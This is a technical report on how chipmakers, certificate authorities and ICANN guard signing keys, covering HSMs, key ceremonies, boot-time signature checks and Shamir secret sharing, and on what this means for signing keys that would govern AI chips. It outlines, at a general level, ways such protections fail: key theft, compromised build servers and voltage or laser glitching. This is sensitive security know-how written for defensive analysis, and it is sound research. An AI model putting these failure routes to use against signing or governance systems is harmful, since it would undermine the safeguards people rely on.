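# How code-signing and firmware-signing keys are guarded in industry, and what this implies for AI chip governance

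## What signing keys protect and how that protection can fail

Code signing means attaching a digital signature to software so that a device can check, before running it, who approved it and whether anyone has changed it since. Phones, laptops and servers rely on it. It matters most for firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip or device, because firmware runs first and everything that runs later depends on it. Each signature is made with a signing key, the secret half of a pair of keys. Anyone who can use that key can approve code for every device that trusts it, and millions of a manufacturer's devices may trust the same few keys.

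### Hashes and signatures

A signature starts with a hash, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any length. Changing a single letter of the file produces a very different hash. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so signing the hash can serve as signing the file.

The signer feeds the hash and the secret key into a signature algorithm. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues for federal agencies, approves three such algorithms. RSA is the easiest to show. The signer picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product n together with a small number e. The signer also uses the primes to compute a secret number d that reverses the effect of e. The signature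 on a hash h is s = hᵈ mod n, the remainder after dividing hᵈ by n. Anyone can verify it by computing sᵉ mod n and checking whether the result equals h.

For example, if the primes are 5 and 11, then n is 55, e can be 3, and d is 27. A hash of 7 gets the signature 28, because 7²⁷ divided by 55 leaves a remainder of 28. To check the signature, the verifier computes 28³ = 21,952 and divides by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7, the original hash. Forging a signature requires d, and finding d requires the two primes. Anyone can factor 55, but real systems add padding and use far larger numbers. A 2,048-bit n has 617 digits, and known methods on ordinary computers cannot factor it, provided that the signer chose the primes at random. If the choice was predictable, an attacker can guess the key without access to the stored copy.

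According to NIST, all of this depends on keeping the private key secret. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the key signed the file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the code is safe or that the key's owner meant to approve it.

### One firmware image, from build server to chip

*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from NIST and the National Security Agency, divides the work among a developer who writes and builds the code, a signer who manages the keys, and a verifier, which for firmware is a component of the device. In the typical case it describes, one company controls all three. Its developers track their changes in a version control system and pass the code to a build system. During development, the company signs trial versions with test keys that products in the field do not accept.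 When a release is ready, one or more approvers examine it and submit it with their approval. The signing system checks the code, the approvals and the accompanying data against company policy, and only then signs with a production key. That key is probably kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates and stores keys, signs with them, and should never reveal them unencrypted. The signing pipeline is the whole route from finished build to signature.

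The signed image can then travel over any channel, even an insecure one, because the device will check it on arrival. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips (including GPUs), provides an unusually well-documented example of this check. A root of trust is the part of a device, usually fixed code plus a stored public key or its hash, from which all later signature checks start. The Caliptra specification, hosted by CHIPS Alliance (2024), lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia among its contributors. It also lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips.

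Before such a chip goes into service, its maker burns a 48-byte hash into fuses, one-time switches that later software cannot reset. The hash covers a list that identifies the maker's public keys. When the chip powers on, it runs boot code from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification sets out what that code does with a firmware image:

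1. It hashes the key list that arrived with the image and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. A mismatch stops the boot.
2. It confirms that the key in use appears on the list, and consults a second set of fuses to see whether the maker has revoked that key.
3. It verifies the signatures on the image's header. The manufacturer supplies two, one from an elliptic-curve key and one from a key of a type designed to resist quantum computers. The device's owner supplies another two. All four must pass.
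4. It hashes the image's table of contents and compares the result with the value in the signed header. It also checks that the security version number in the table is no lower than the minimum in the fuses, which keeps out old releases with known flaws.
5. It hashes each piece of firmware and compares the result with the table. If everything matches, the firmware runs.

Only the header carries signatures. It contains the hash of the table, and the table contains the hashes of the code, so changing any byte makes one of the comparisons fail. The fuses hold a hash instead of the keys themselves to save space, because one of the newer public keys takes up 2,592 bytes.

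Firmware that has passed this check can check the next program in the same way, which creates a chain of trust. OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust. Its *Secure Boot* documentation describes a ROM that checks an updatable extension signed by the company that set up the chip. The extension checks a bootloader signed by the chip's current owner, and the owner's code may check further programs. A flaw early in the chain undermines everything after it, and a ROM cannot be fixed once the chip is made, so OpenTitan keeps its ROM as simple as possible.

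### Root keys, certificates and revocation

If a company signed everything with one key, it would need that key within reach every day, and a single theft would compromise everything it signs. Larger systems use intermediate keys for daily signing and a root key, normally kept offline, to approve them. The holder of the root key approves an intermediate key by signing a certificate, which is a statement that binds a public key to a name or a purpose. An organisation that issues certificates is called a certificate authority (CA). A device needs to store only the root's public key, which it uses to check the certificate. It then uses the public key in the certificate to check the code. If someone steals an intermediate key, the holder of the root key can approve a replacement without changing what the device stores.

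A stolen key still works until it is revoked, meaning that devices are set to reject it. Revocation can apply to a key, a certificate or a particular signed file. An operating system with a network connection can look up revoked certificates. It can also keep accepting legitimate code signed before the theft, as Cooper and colleagues explain, if an independent server has timestamped each signature. Boot code in ROM generally has no network connection or trusted clock, so chipmakers use fuses instead. In Caliptra, each elliptic-curve key has one fuse bit that disables it, and the list holds at most four such keys, so a maker can use no more than four over the life of a chip.

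Fuses help only on devices that someone updates. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that one flawed but validly signed release could stay exploitable indefinitely on chips whose stored minimum version still allows it. Most owners want the fix, but an owner who wants to keep the flaw will decline the update. OpenTitan's scheme for the keys of the company that set up the chip has a stricter limit. Devices made after a theft is discovered can mark the stolen key invalid, but OpenTitan says the scheme does not protect devices made earlier.

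For this reason, Cooper and colleagues advise against making trust anchors, their term for the public keys that a device starts from, permanent. Chip designers still use permanent ones because an attacker might also be able to replace any stored key that the maker can replace.

### Three kinds of failure

The white paper lists five threats to a signing system: theft of the key, certificates issued without authority, misplaced trust in keys or certificates, signatures on unauthorised code, and weak cryptography. Sorting failures by what the attacker gets, and including faults in the device, is more useful for judging how well an organisation guards a key. This gives three kinds of failure, each illustrated here with an invented example.

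Someone may steal or guess the secret key. For example, an intruder might copy a chipmaker's key from a forgotten backup and sign firmware at home. The attacker can then sign anything at any time, and the chipmaker's logs will not record it. Guessing the key also gives the attacker a working copy, and is arguably worse in one respect because guards, cameras and tamper sensors cannot detect it.

The genuine key may be used to sign something that should not be signed. For example, an engineer in a hurry might submit a test build with its security checks switched off, and the signing server might sign it for release. Cooper and colleagues name honest mistakes, poor controls, insiders and intrusions as causes. An HSM gives little protection here because it prevents the key from being copied but still signs whatever an authorised request contains. The defences are procedural: separate roles, logs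 that someone reads, and a quorum of authorised people who must act together. The damage is usually narrower than after a key theft because the attacker has only certain signed files and cannot sign more.

The device's signature check may be faulty, so that an attacker doesn't need a valid signature. For example, if a boot ROM compares only the first byte of each hash, an attacker can find an altered image that passes after a few hundred tries. Hardware tampering can have the same result. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) lists voltage and laser glitching as ways to make a circuit skip a security check. A verifier that accepts keys never intended for code signing has much the same defect. Guarding the company's signing key doesn't prevent any of these attacks, and if the fault is in the ROM, the only full fix is a new chip.

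These categories can be hard to tell apart from outside. A valid signature on malicious firmware does not show whether the key was stolen or misused. An intruder who controls a signing server for a month can do nearly as much harm as a thief who has the key, even though the intruder never holds it.

### What a governance key would sign

A governance key is a signing key whose signatures would determine what an AI chip may run, report or refuse under a policy. Proposals have such keys sign the firmware that enforces the policy, usage licences and policy updates. A usage licence is a small file that permits a particular chip to do a set amount of work, after which the chip halts until it receives a new one. On policy updates, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes firmware that enforces a ruleset, which anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states might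 have the power to change. In Petrie's 2024 design, the key that signs firmware is more powerful than the key that signs licences. A regulator's key signs the licences, but the public key for checking them sits inside firmware that the chipmaker signs, so whoever holds the chipmaker's key could issue firmware that ignores the regulator. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) say in *Resourced Authority* that whoever holds the licence signing key that the chip trusts is the governance authority.

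There is almost no direct evidence on how safe the keys used to govern AI chips would be. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for verifying treaties are also the least mature. Industrial practice is the best substitute for direct evidence, because governance keys would depend on the same equipment and habits. Petrie's 2025 paper warns that a thief with the authorisation keys could make unlimited valid licences, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Careful companies already use most of the remedies it proposes: HSMs, quorums, physical access controls and encrypted backups in several places. The comparison is limited, however, because governance keys might have to withstand attacks by states, possibly including the chip's owner. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from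 the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that chips already carry much of the required machinery, but that commercial versions are typically not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Written rules are the easiest evidence to find, but they show only how keys are meant to be guarded. NIST warns that conforming to its signature standard does not make an implementation secure. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a NIST bulletin, reports that organisations do not always apply adequate controls when they sign code. Rules can also leave out important protections, as when the Caliptra specification describes operational security during manufacturing as critical but places it out of scope.

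Companies' descriptions of their own systems come closer to practice, but operators describe themselves favourably and choose what to omit. Auditors are outsiders, though the audited organisation usually pays them, and they usually see samples and records more than daily work. Incident reports show what went wrong, but the public record is selective because undetected thefts produce no report and a company that detects one may have reasons to keep quiet. Laboratory research can prove that a fault exists. It leans towards devices that researchers can buy and public keys that they can collect, so it provides more evidence about faulty checks and guessable keys than about what happens inside a signing room. Governments guard some of the most valuable keys, but what they publish is mostly rules, and records of how well people followed those rules tend to stay classified.

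## Written rules for hardware security modules and key ceremonies

Written rules for signing keys mostly cover the device that holds the key and the procedure for creating or using the key. For important keys, the device is nearly always a hardware security module (HSM).

### What an HSM does

An HSM is a small, single-purpose computer. Another computer, the host, sends it a hash and the name of a key, and the HSM sends back a signature while the key stays inside. Aumasson's *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets* draws on seven years' experience with three models at a firm that holds digital assets for banks. Inside its tamper-resistant shell, an HSM has a processor with cryptographic accelerators and runs a minimal version of Linux with ordinary software libraries. It can therefore have bugs like any other computer, and Aumasson warns that some models may lack standard defences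 that make bugs harder to exploit.

An HSM helps most after a break-in, because an intruder who cannot copy the key can sign only while they still have access. The team behind CalyxOS (2026), an Android-based phone operating system, gives this as a reason for using HSMs but concedes that an intelligence agency with physical access might still extract a key.

### What the certificates test

The best-known certificate for HSMs is FIPS 140, a US federal standard for cryptographic modules. Accredited laboratories test each product, checking among other things that it runs approved algorithms correctly. The standard has four levels:

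| Level | Protection against tampering | Control over operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show when someone has opened the device | Operators prove that they hold a role |
| 3 | A strong enclosure; opening a cover erases unencrypted keys | Operators prove their individual identity |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, which erases unencrypted keys; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | As level 3; the newer version of the standard adds a second factor |

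The newer version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from an international standard, and NIST describes few major technical changes from FIPS 140-2. According to the security vendor Encryption Consulting, the new version adds testing at the higher levels against non-invasive attacks, such as reading a key from a device's power consumption. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date to move the remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to a historical list.

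Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, a vendor or an industry group first writes a document stating what the product should protect and against which threats, and a laboratory then evaluates the product against that document. The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, indicates how thorough the evaluation was. At EAL4 the laboratory examines the design and some of the source code, and a plus sign means the evaluation also met extra requirements. Two products can hold EAL4+ certificates for protecting quite different things, so a buyer has to read the underlying document.

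Both schemes test the product and leave its use to the owner. A level 3 HSM checks the identity of its operators, but the certificate does not cover whom the owner enrolled or how many servers store a password for the HSM. Aumasson points out that anyone who steals the credentials of a program that calls the HSM can make unfiltered requests. The HSM also cannot distinguish a tested release from malware, because it receives only a hash. Research on certified chips has shown that certification has not always caught badly generated keys.

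An owner can narrow this gap by loading custom code into the HSM. Aumasson describes modules that sign only after checking that a quorum has approved the request. But custom code adds to the software inside the most sensitive device, where a bug could leak the key. Cloud HSM services do not allow custom code.

CalyxOS chose logging instead, because whoever operates its HSM could sign a malicious app. The HSM records every operation and stops when the log is full, so the team's software copies the entries to a file store that accepts additions but no changes. The entries contain little detail, and the HSM does not sign them. To investigate an incident, the team would need to have kept every file it signed.

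### The ceremony for the internet's root key

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for generating or using an important key. The best public example is the ceremony for the root key of the domain name system (DNS), although that key does not sign code. DNS translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and a chain of signatures, starting with the root key, lets computers check the answers. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, operates the root key through an affiliate and publishes the ceremony records under the name IANA. The root key signs the keys that the company Verisign uses for everyday signing. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* page, ceremonies usually take place four times a year.

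Each ceremony follows a script, which can be detailed. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018) has 28 pages, with a space at each step for initials and the time. In one step, a participant opens the safe and records this on its log sheet. In the next, the same person takes out the HSM, a laptop and a start-up disc and places them where everyone can see them.

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to access ICANN's key. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together. Two safe controllers give access to the HSM and to the credentials that activate it. Three of seven crypto officers then open deposit boxes with their own physical keys and take out their credentials. The officers come from outside the organisations that run the root. IANA's *Trusted Community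 Representatives* page lists 14 of them, seven for each of the two sites. It also lists 12 backups and seven people who hold shares of a recovery key.

The participants start by checking that nobody has touched the equipment since the last ceremony. The HSM and the credentials are in numbered, tamper-evident bags, and the numbers must match the earlier record. APNIC's *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry, explains that the participants should stop if anyone has reason to doubt the state of the equipment.

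The administrator then starts a laptop that has no network connection, using an operating system image that IANA publishes. Three officers insert their credentials into the HSM one at a time. Some credentials also need a PIN, but security doesn't depend on it, because IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card. The officers must stay while the HSM is active.

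At this point in most ceremonies, the HSM signs Verisign's keys for the next three months. When ICANN needs a new root key, the HSM generates it then. The practice statement requires a test that the key's two secret numbers are prime, with a chance of error below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but this test does not show that the numbers were unpredictable.

The HSM also backs up each new key by encrypting it under another key (key wrapping) and copying the result onto two smartcards or backup HSMs for each site. Staff seal these in numbered bags and carry them to the sites in person. ICANN may not use the new key until every copy has arrived. If staff lose track of any copy on the way, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it.

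At the end, the participants seal everything in new bags, record the numbers and return the equipment to the safes. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) page provides footage from three cameras, the annotated script, the signing logs and the HSM's own log. It also has a certificate for the destruction of two old HSMs.

### How much protection the quorum gives

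IANA says it chose the numbers so that, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of a dishonest group large enough to misuse the key is below one in a million. A rough calculation for signing also gives a chance below that limit. At 5%, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Each of the two safe controller posts has two candidates, and the chance that at least one of a pair is dishonest is 9.75%. With one administrator and one witness at 5% each, the combined chance is 0.0038 × 0.0975² × 0.05², or about 9 in 100 million.

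The result depends heavily on the assumed dishonesty rate, and at 20% it is about 1 in 1,300. The calculation also assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, so it is of little use for estimating the risk from a government that can bribe or threaten several people at once.

The non-exportable key also tied ICANN to one HSM vendor. In April 2023, IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) announced that this vendor was leaving the business. Its HSMs were the only suitable devices with a level 4 certificate, and they could not transfer a key to another vendor's product. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* page lists the root key generated two weeks after the announcement as abandoned. ICANN generated another in 2024 on new HSMs, and its policy now accepts devices at FIPS 140-3 level 3, including ones still under review.

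ICANN scheduled the new root key to take over on 11 October 2026, and by July more than 95% of the DNS servers that report their status had accepted it. A chipmaker in the same position would need spare keys prepared in advance, because a chip that trusts only the keys identified in its fuses cannot add a new one over the network the way those servers can.

### Splitting a key among several people

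ICANN's recovery key is split so that any five of seven holders can rebuild it. The method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides a secret in a formula and gives each person one value of that formula. Suppose that the secret is 5 and any three people should be able to recover it. The organiser picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x² mod 17

where "mod 17" means taking the remainder after division by 17. The first person receives f(1) = 10. The second receives f(2) = 2, because 5 + 6 + 8 = 19. The third receives f(3) = 15, because 5 + 9 + 18 = 32. The secret is f(0), and for any formula of this shape f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3). The three people therefore compute 3·10 − 3·2 + 15 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5.

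Two people learn nothing about the secret by combining their shares. The first two can work out only that it equals 30 − 6 = 24, or 7 mod 17, plus a third share they do not know. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Real systems use far larger numbers. The organiser can also issue more shares, such as f(4) = 15 and f(5) = 2, and any three can still recover the secret.

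Splitting a key among several people is different from requiring several people to authorise an HSM to use it. When people combine their shares, the whole key exists again on the machine where they combine them. If that machine is an ordinary computer, anyone who controls it can copy the key and later sign without the group. With an HSM quorum, the key stays in the device and each session needs a new quorum, but the protection depends on the HSM enforcing that rule.

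ICANN uses both methods. The three officers authorise the HSM to sign, while the recovery shares rebuild only the key that encrypts the backups. IANA lists the seven recovery holders under six countries, with two in the United States, so any five span at least four countries. But both sites that hold the HSMs are in the United States, and the quorum would not stop a government that seized a device and defeated its tamper protection.

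### A review of one ceremony's scripts

CalyxOS's key ceremony shows that a small organisation can take careful precautions with cheap equipment. Just before the ceremony, the team bought a laptop from a randomly chosen shop so that no attacker could tamper with it in advance. The operator computed the hash of the disc that held the scripts and read the hash aloud for everyone to check. The laptop stayed offline throughout.

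The scripts set up two HSMs, one for daily use and one as a backup, with separate credentials for an operator, an administrator and an auditor. They also created a wrapping key and split it into five shares, any three of which can restore it. The choice of laptop was important because this HSM model cannot split a key itself, so software on the laptop had to hold the whole wrapping key briefly.

*Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (January 2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists three findings from a week spent examining the scripts. The most serious, rated medium, was that the scripts did not check the HSMs' factory reset well enough to rule out rogue administrator keys. If someone had planted such a key before delivery, it might have survived the reset and given that person control of the HSM later. The other two findings were rated informational. The password for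 the signing credential had less than 80 bits of entropy (fewer than about 10²⁴ equally likely possibilities), and some keys had permissions they did not need.

Witnesses would probably have missed all three weaknesses, because they could have been present even if the participants had followed the script perfectly. A ceremony needs someone to review the script beforehand as well as people to watch the ceremony itself.

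### Rules for publicly trusted code signing

Companies that want operating systems such as Windows to recognise their signatures usually buy a code-signing certificate from a certificate authority (CA). The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and software suppliers, writes the rules for these certificates. The current version, 3.11.0, is dated 16 June 2026.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) require a CA to follow a script when generating a root key, and either to have a qualified auditor witness the generation or to record all of it on video. An auditor must also report on whether the CA followed its procedure. For intermediate keys that the CA or an affiliate operates, the script and the witness or video are only recommended. Several people must take part in generating any CA key, and at least two in backing it up or recovering it. The document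 has a heading for quorum control but no text under it.

The CA/Browser Forum requires a certificate authority (CA) to keep its own keys in a device with a FIPS level 3 certificate or a suitable Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 or higher. Its rules for the CA's customers, called subscribers, are weaker. Many subscribers could once keep their keys outside certified hardware. *Ballot CSC-13*, which Microsoft proposed in 2022, ended this, and a later ballot extended the deadline to 1 June 2023. Since then, subscribers have had to keep every key in hardware certified to at least FIPS 140-2 level 2 or EAL4+. A level 2 device shows signs of tampering but need not erase its keys. The subscriber can own the device, rent one from a cloud provider or use a signing service, which must meet level 3.

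The CA must also verify that the subscriber uses such hardware, in one of seven ways:

- The CA sends the subscriber a device with the key already inside.
- The device signs a statement that it generated the key and will not export it, which the CA checks against the manufacturer's certificate.
- The subscriber generates the key with software that the CA prescribes and a suitable device.
- The subscriber provides an internal or external IT audit.
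- The subscriber provides a report on how its cloud key service is configured.
- An auditor whom the CA approves watches the key's creation and signs a report.
- The subscriber provides an agreement that it uses a compliant signing service.

These methods differ greatly in strength. The CA may accept the device's signed statement, which is technical evidence about one key, but it may also accept an internal audit, which is the subscriber's word about its own practice.

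Code-signing certificates issued since 1 March 2026 may last no more than 460 days, down from 39 months, so a thief who takes a key unnoticed has less time to sign new code under its certificate. The limit gives less protection against code the thief has already signed, because a timestamp can keep a signature valid after the certificate expires.

The CA/Browser Forum has also discussed automated checks of certificates for errors and weekly checks for weak keys. In its *2026-05-14 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2026), the only open issue was when the checks should take effect. The proposal was still under discussion in the group's *2026-06-11 Minutes* (2026), and the person leading it was about to leave his CA.

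### How far the rules reach

Written rules let auditors and witnesses check whether a ceremony was done correctly, but even ICANN's ceremonies often have exceptions, or departures from the script. One crypto officer, writing for the Latin American internet registry LACNIC, described a ceremony as the first in two years with no exceptions. Outsiders can examine these exceptions because ICANN publishes its records, but few other key holders publish comparable records. A ceremony can also produce a bad key, as one at the certificate authority eMudhra did.

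The larger gap for firmware is that the Forum's rules exclude companies that run their own certificate systems for internal purposes, if no software supplier distributes their root certificates. A chipmaker that burns a hash of its own public keys into its chips needs no certificate from a CA, so the Forum's rules on hardware, witnesses and audits do not bind it. Outsiders have to rely largely on what the company chooses to publish.

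## How chipmakers say they sign firmware

The fullest public account of a chipmaker's signing pipeline comes from IBM, which designs the POWER processors for its large servers. *Power Code Signing Process* (Engel, 2020) describes IBM's signing server, who may use it and its weaknesses. Other companies mostly publish what their chips check and say little about what happens before firmware is signed. Together, the companies' documents cover most of the route from source code to finished chip, though no single company's documents cover all of it.

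### From source code to signature

The pipeline starts with reviewed source code, which a build server compiles. According to CHIPS Alliance, a Caliptra image carries an identifier for the source code version it was built from. The identifier is in the image's table of contents, so the signature covers it.

The signing key can be far from the build server because only a hash has to reach the key. In the offline procedure in OpenTitan's *Signing Guide*, the build system adds the public key and a description of the image, then computes the hash. Staff take the hash to a secure facility, hold a signing ceremony and bring back the signature, which the build system attaches to the image.

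IBM uses a server so that staff can request signatures remotely. A request goes through these steps:

1. A named person writes a request with the project, the data to sign and a comment for the log. IBM does not allow shared build accounts to do this.
2. The person uploads the request to a private folder on the signing server. They must type a passphrase each time and may not store it in a file.
3. The server identifies the person from the folder and checks that they may sign for that project. It can also check the staff directory, and people who leave IBM lose access automatically.
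4. The HSM signs with the project's key, and the server puts the result in the folder.
5. The server logs the request and notifies the project's auditors.

The company can then test the signed image and release it. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of data centres, describes such a test in *Anchoring Trust*. It installed signed firmware on a few servers with AMD processors and confirmed that they started. It then installed an unsigned version, and the servers did not start.

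IBM's backups could expose its signing keys. The HSM generates each signing key and encrypts it under a master key, and IBM stores the encrypted copies as ordinary files. The master key is split into three parts, kept on removable media and paper, with copies on and off site. Anyone with all three parts and the encrypted files could set up another HSM with the same signing keys, which is how IBM makes a spare. Engel therefore bars the people who hold the master key from accessing the signing keys, and the server's administrator from accessing the master key.

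### How a compromised build gets a valid signature

Suppose an intruder controls the build server. Developers review clean source code, but the server adds a few malicious instructions while compiling it. The server then hashes the altered image, an authorised person requests a signature, and the HSM signs the hash. Every chip accepts the firmware, even though nobody has stolen the key or broken a signing rule. Approvers are unlikely to notice the change because they usually read source code and test results, not the millions of bytes that the compiler produces. Tests can also miss code that stays inactive until a certain date.

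Engel acknowledges this weakness. At IBM, the person who builds the firmware can have any image signed without approval, and the auditors hear about it only afterwards. The server's administrator and the developer of the signing software could also remove the authorisation checks or alter the logs. IBM mainly guards against abuse by choosing these people carefully.

Reproducible builds guard against a compromised build server. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same bytes. A company can then build each release on two separately managed systems and sign only if the hashes match, so an intruder would have to alter both systems in the same way. CHIPS Alliance promises repeatable build environments in its *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*. Outsiders can repeat the build to check open-source firmware, but only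 the company and those it gives access can do this for closed firmware. Repeating a build also doesn't help if the malicious code is in the source or if both systems use the same corrupted compiler.

A signed build record is the build system's signed statement that a particular source version produced a file with a particular hash. A signing service that requires this record can reject an image that an engineer compiled on a laptop. The record also helps investigators trace a bad release. But an intruder who fully controls the build system can make it sign false records. Caliptra's source identifier has a similar limit, because a compromised build could put the correct identifier on altered code. To detect this, someone has to rebuild that source version and compare the result.

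### Independent review of firmware

Firmware that exactly matches its source code can still be unsafe. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, lists exploitable bugs and unpatched flaws as threats in its *Common Security Threats*. In 2023 it launched SAFE, a review programme in which a chipmaker or other vendor gives an outside security firm its design documents and source code.

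In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) explain how their firm, NCC Group, carries out these reviews. The reviewers first work out which attacks the product should withstand. The basic review looks for flaws in individual components, a broader one also covers how components interact, and the most demanding adds physical attacks. The vendor then fixes what it can, and the firm tests again. In one recent project, the reviewers tried to disrupt a chip so that it would skip its firmware checks, and within a short time showed that such attacks were plausible.

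In one of these reviews, NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, and its developers addressed them before the report came out. Microsoft (2023) named AMD as one of the first companies to prototype publishing a short SAFE report, for its MI300X, a GPU used for AI.

A SAFE review has no pass mark, and the vendor decides whether to publish anything. Each report covers one version of the firmware, so a new release needs another review. The customer also needs to know that the chip is running the reviewed version. Microsoft said Intel would demonstrate a way to check this, with a computer reporting what firmware it is running and the customer comparing that with the published reviews. The review process that Kondziela and colleagues describe covers the product's security but not how the vendor guards its signing keys.

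### Development keys and production keys

Engineers constantly sign trial versions of firmware, so they use development keys that are easy to reach. According to a document hosted by QEMU, an open-source project that emulates computers, POWER chips can use a development key pair whose secret half anyone can download. The production key stays in an HSM inside its owner's manufacturing facility. Open Se Cura, another open-source project, includes secret development keys in its source code, in a folder called *Signing Keys*. OpenTitan's engineers keep their development keys on personal security tokens.

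This is safe only if finished products reject development keys. An OpenTitan chip records its lifecycle stage in write-once memory, which determines the keys it accepts. In the production stage, it accepts only production keys. A chip that goes back to the manufacturer for repair can enter a state in which it accepts test keys again, so the manufacturer must control who can put it in that state.

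Companies can also forget to replace the test keys, and some have shipped computers that trusted them. AMI, which supplies boot firmware to computer makers, describes two safeguards against this in *An Efficient Approach Toward System Development Requires a Commitment to Best Practices* (2024). Its firmware shows a warning on the setup screen if test keys remain, and AMI offers a signing service that keeps production keys in a cloud HSM.

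### How the chip learns which key to trust

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a chip can receive the hashes of its maker's keys at the factory:

1. A new chip arrives with all its fuses at zero. A test machine checks the chip and burns in secret codes that control its later changes of state.
2. The machine moves the chip into a manufacturing state. It then burns in the hashes of the maker's public keys and sets up a secret unique to that chip.
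3. The chip produces a request for an identity certificate, which later lets it prove that it is genuine. An HSM on an isolated factory network checks the request and signs the certificate.
4. The machine moves the chip into its production state. The chip cannot go back to an earlier state.

The guide's fuse layout has room for the hashes of 16 key lists, so a maker that uses it has far more replacement keys than a single list provides. But the maker must choose them before the chip leaves manufacturing.

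Someone who replaced the hash at the factory could make a chip trust an outsider's firmware without stealing a key. The maker would probably notice, because its own firmware would no longer start on that chip. The guide excludes the security of the factory equipment, although it is written partly for companies that use outside contractors to test their chips.

### Who signs what

Chipmakers divide control over firmware in different ways:

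| Design | What the chipmaker signs | What others sign | Can the device's owner add a signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Boot Guard | Intel's internal processor code and the module that checks boot firmware | The equipment maker signs the boot firmware | No separate owner signature |
| AMD Platform Secure Boot | The secure processor's firmware and a certificate for the equipment maker's key | The equipment maker signs the first part of the boot firmware | No separate owner signature |
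| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | All GPU firmware | Nothing | No |
| Caliptra | Caliptra's firmware | The owner signs the same firmware | Yes |
| OpenTitan | The first updatable stage | The owner signs every later stage | For later stages only |

Boot firmware is the code on a computer's main board that starts the machine before the operating system loads. With Intel's Boot Guard, the equipment maker stores a hash of its public key in a write-once part of the chipset. *Intel® Boot Guard* explains that Intel's module checks only the first block of boot firmware, because checking everything would take too long. That block then checks the rest. Eclypsium's *The Keys to the Kingdom and the Intel Boot Process* adds that only Intel has the key for microcode, the processor's internal code. So a thief who steals an equipment maker's Boot Guard key, as happened to MSI, can't use it to sign Intel's own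 code.

AMD places a small secure processor inside the main one. The secure processor starts first and checks its own firmware against AMD's root key. According to Cloudflare, the equipment maker sends AMD its public key, AMD signs it, and the signed key goes into the firmware image. In a statement published by ServeTheHome, AMD says equipment makers then set fuses that bind the processor to their key. IOActive (2024) describes another fuse that stops the processor from accepting boot firmware signed by AMD. Cloudflare says setting this fuse is optional, so on some machines an attacker may be able to sign boot firmware with either AMD's key or the equipment maker's.

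Cloudflare also says that one leaked key would not be enough to compromise the system, which seems too optimistic. AMD's certificate for the equipment maker's key is already in the firmware image, so a thief with only the equipment maker's secret key could sign new boot firmware and reuse the certificate. The equipment maker could revoke the key with a fuse counter, but the counter has only four bits, and revocation protects only machines that receive the update.

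The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs check their firmware. A security processor starts from ROM and checks the next piece of firmware, which checks and loads the GPU's main management firmware. The public key for the first check arrives with the firmware, so the check is worthless unless the chip can also recognise the key. The kernel documentation doesn't explain how the GPU does this. In BlueField, NVIDIA's line of data-centre network processors, the ROM compares the public key with a hash in the fuses, according to NVIDIA's secure boot documentation.

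According to a reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*, NVIDIA must write all firmware that runs on the GPU. The writer's role is unclear, but the claim fits the kernel documentation, which mentions no key belonging to the GPU's owner. NVIDIA made a different choice for its automotive chips, which accept software signed by the equipment maker, according to its *Authentication and Validation of Binaries*.

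IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (2018) defines firmware ownership as the authority to install and update a device's firmware. By that definition, NVIDIA still owns a GPU's firmware after selling the GPU. NVIDIA's control would make a policy easier to enforce through firmware, but would also make its signing key a single point of failure.

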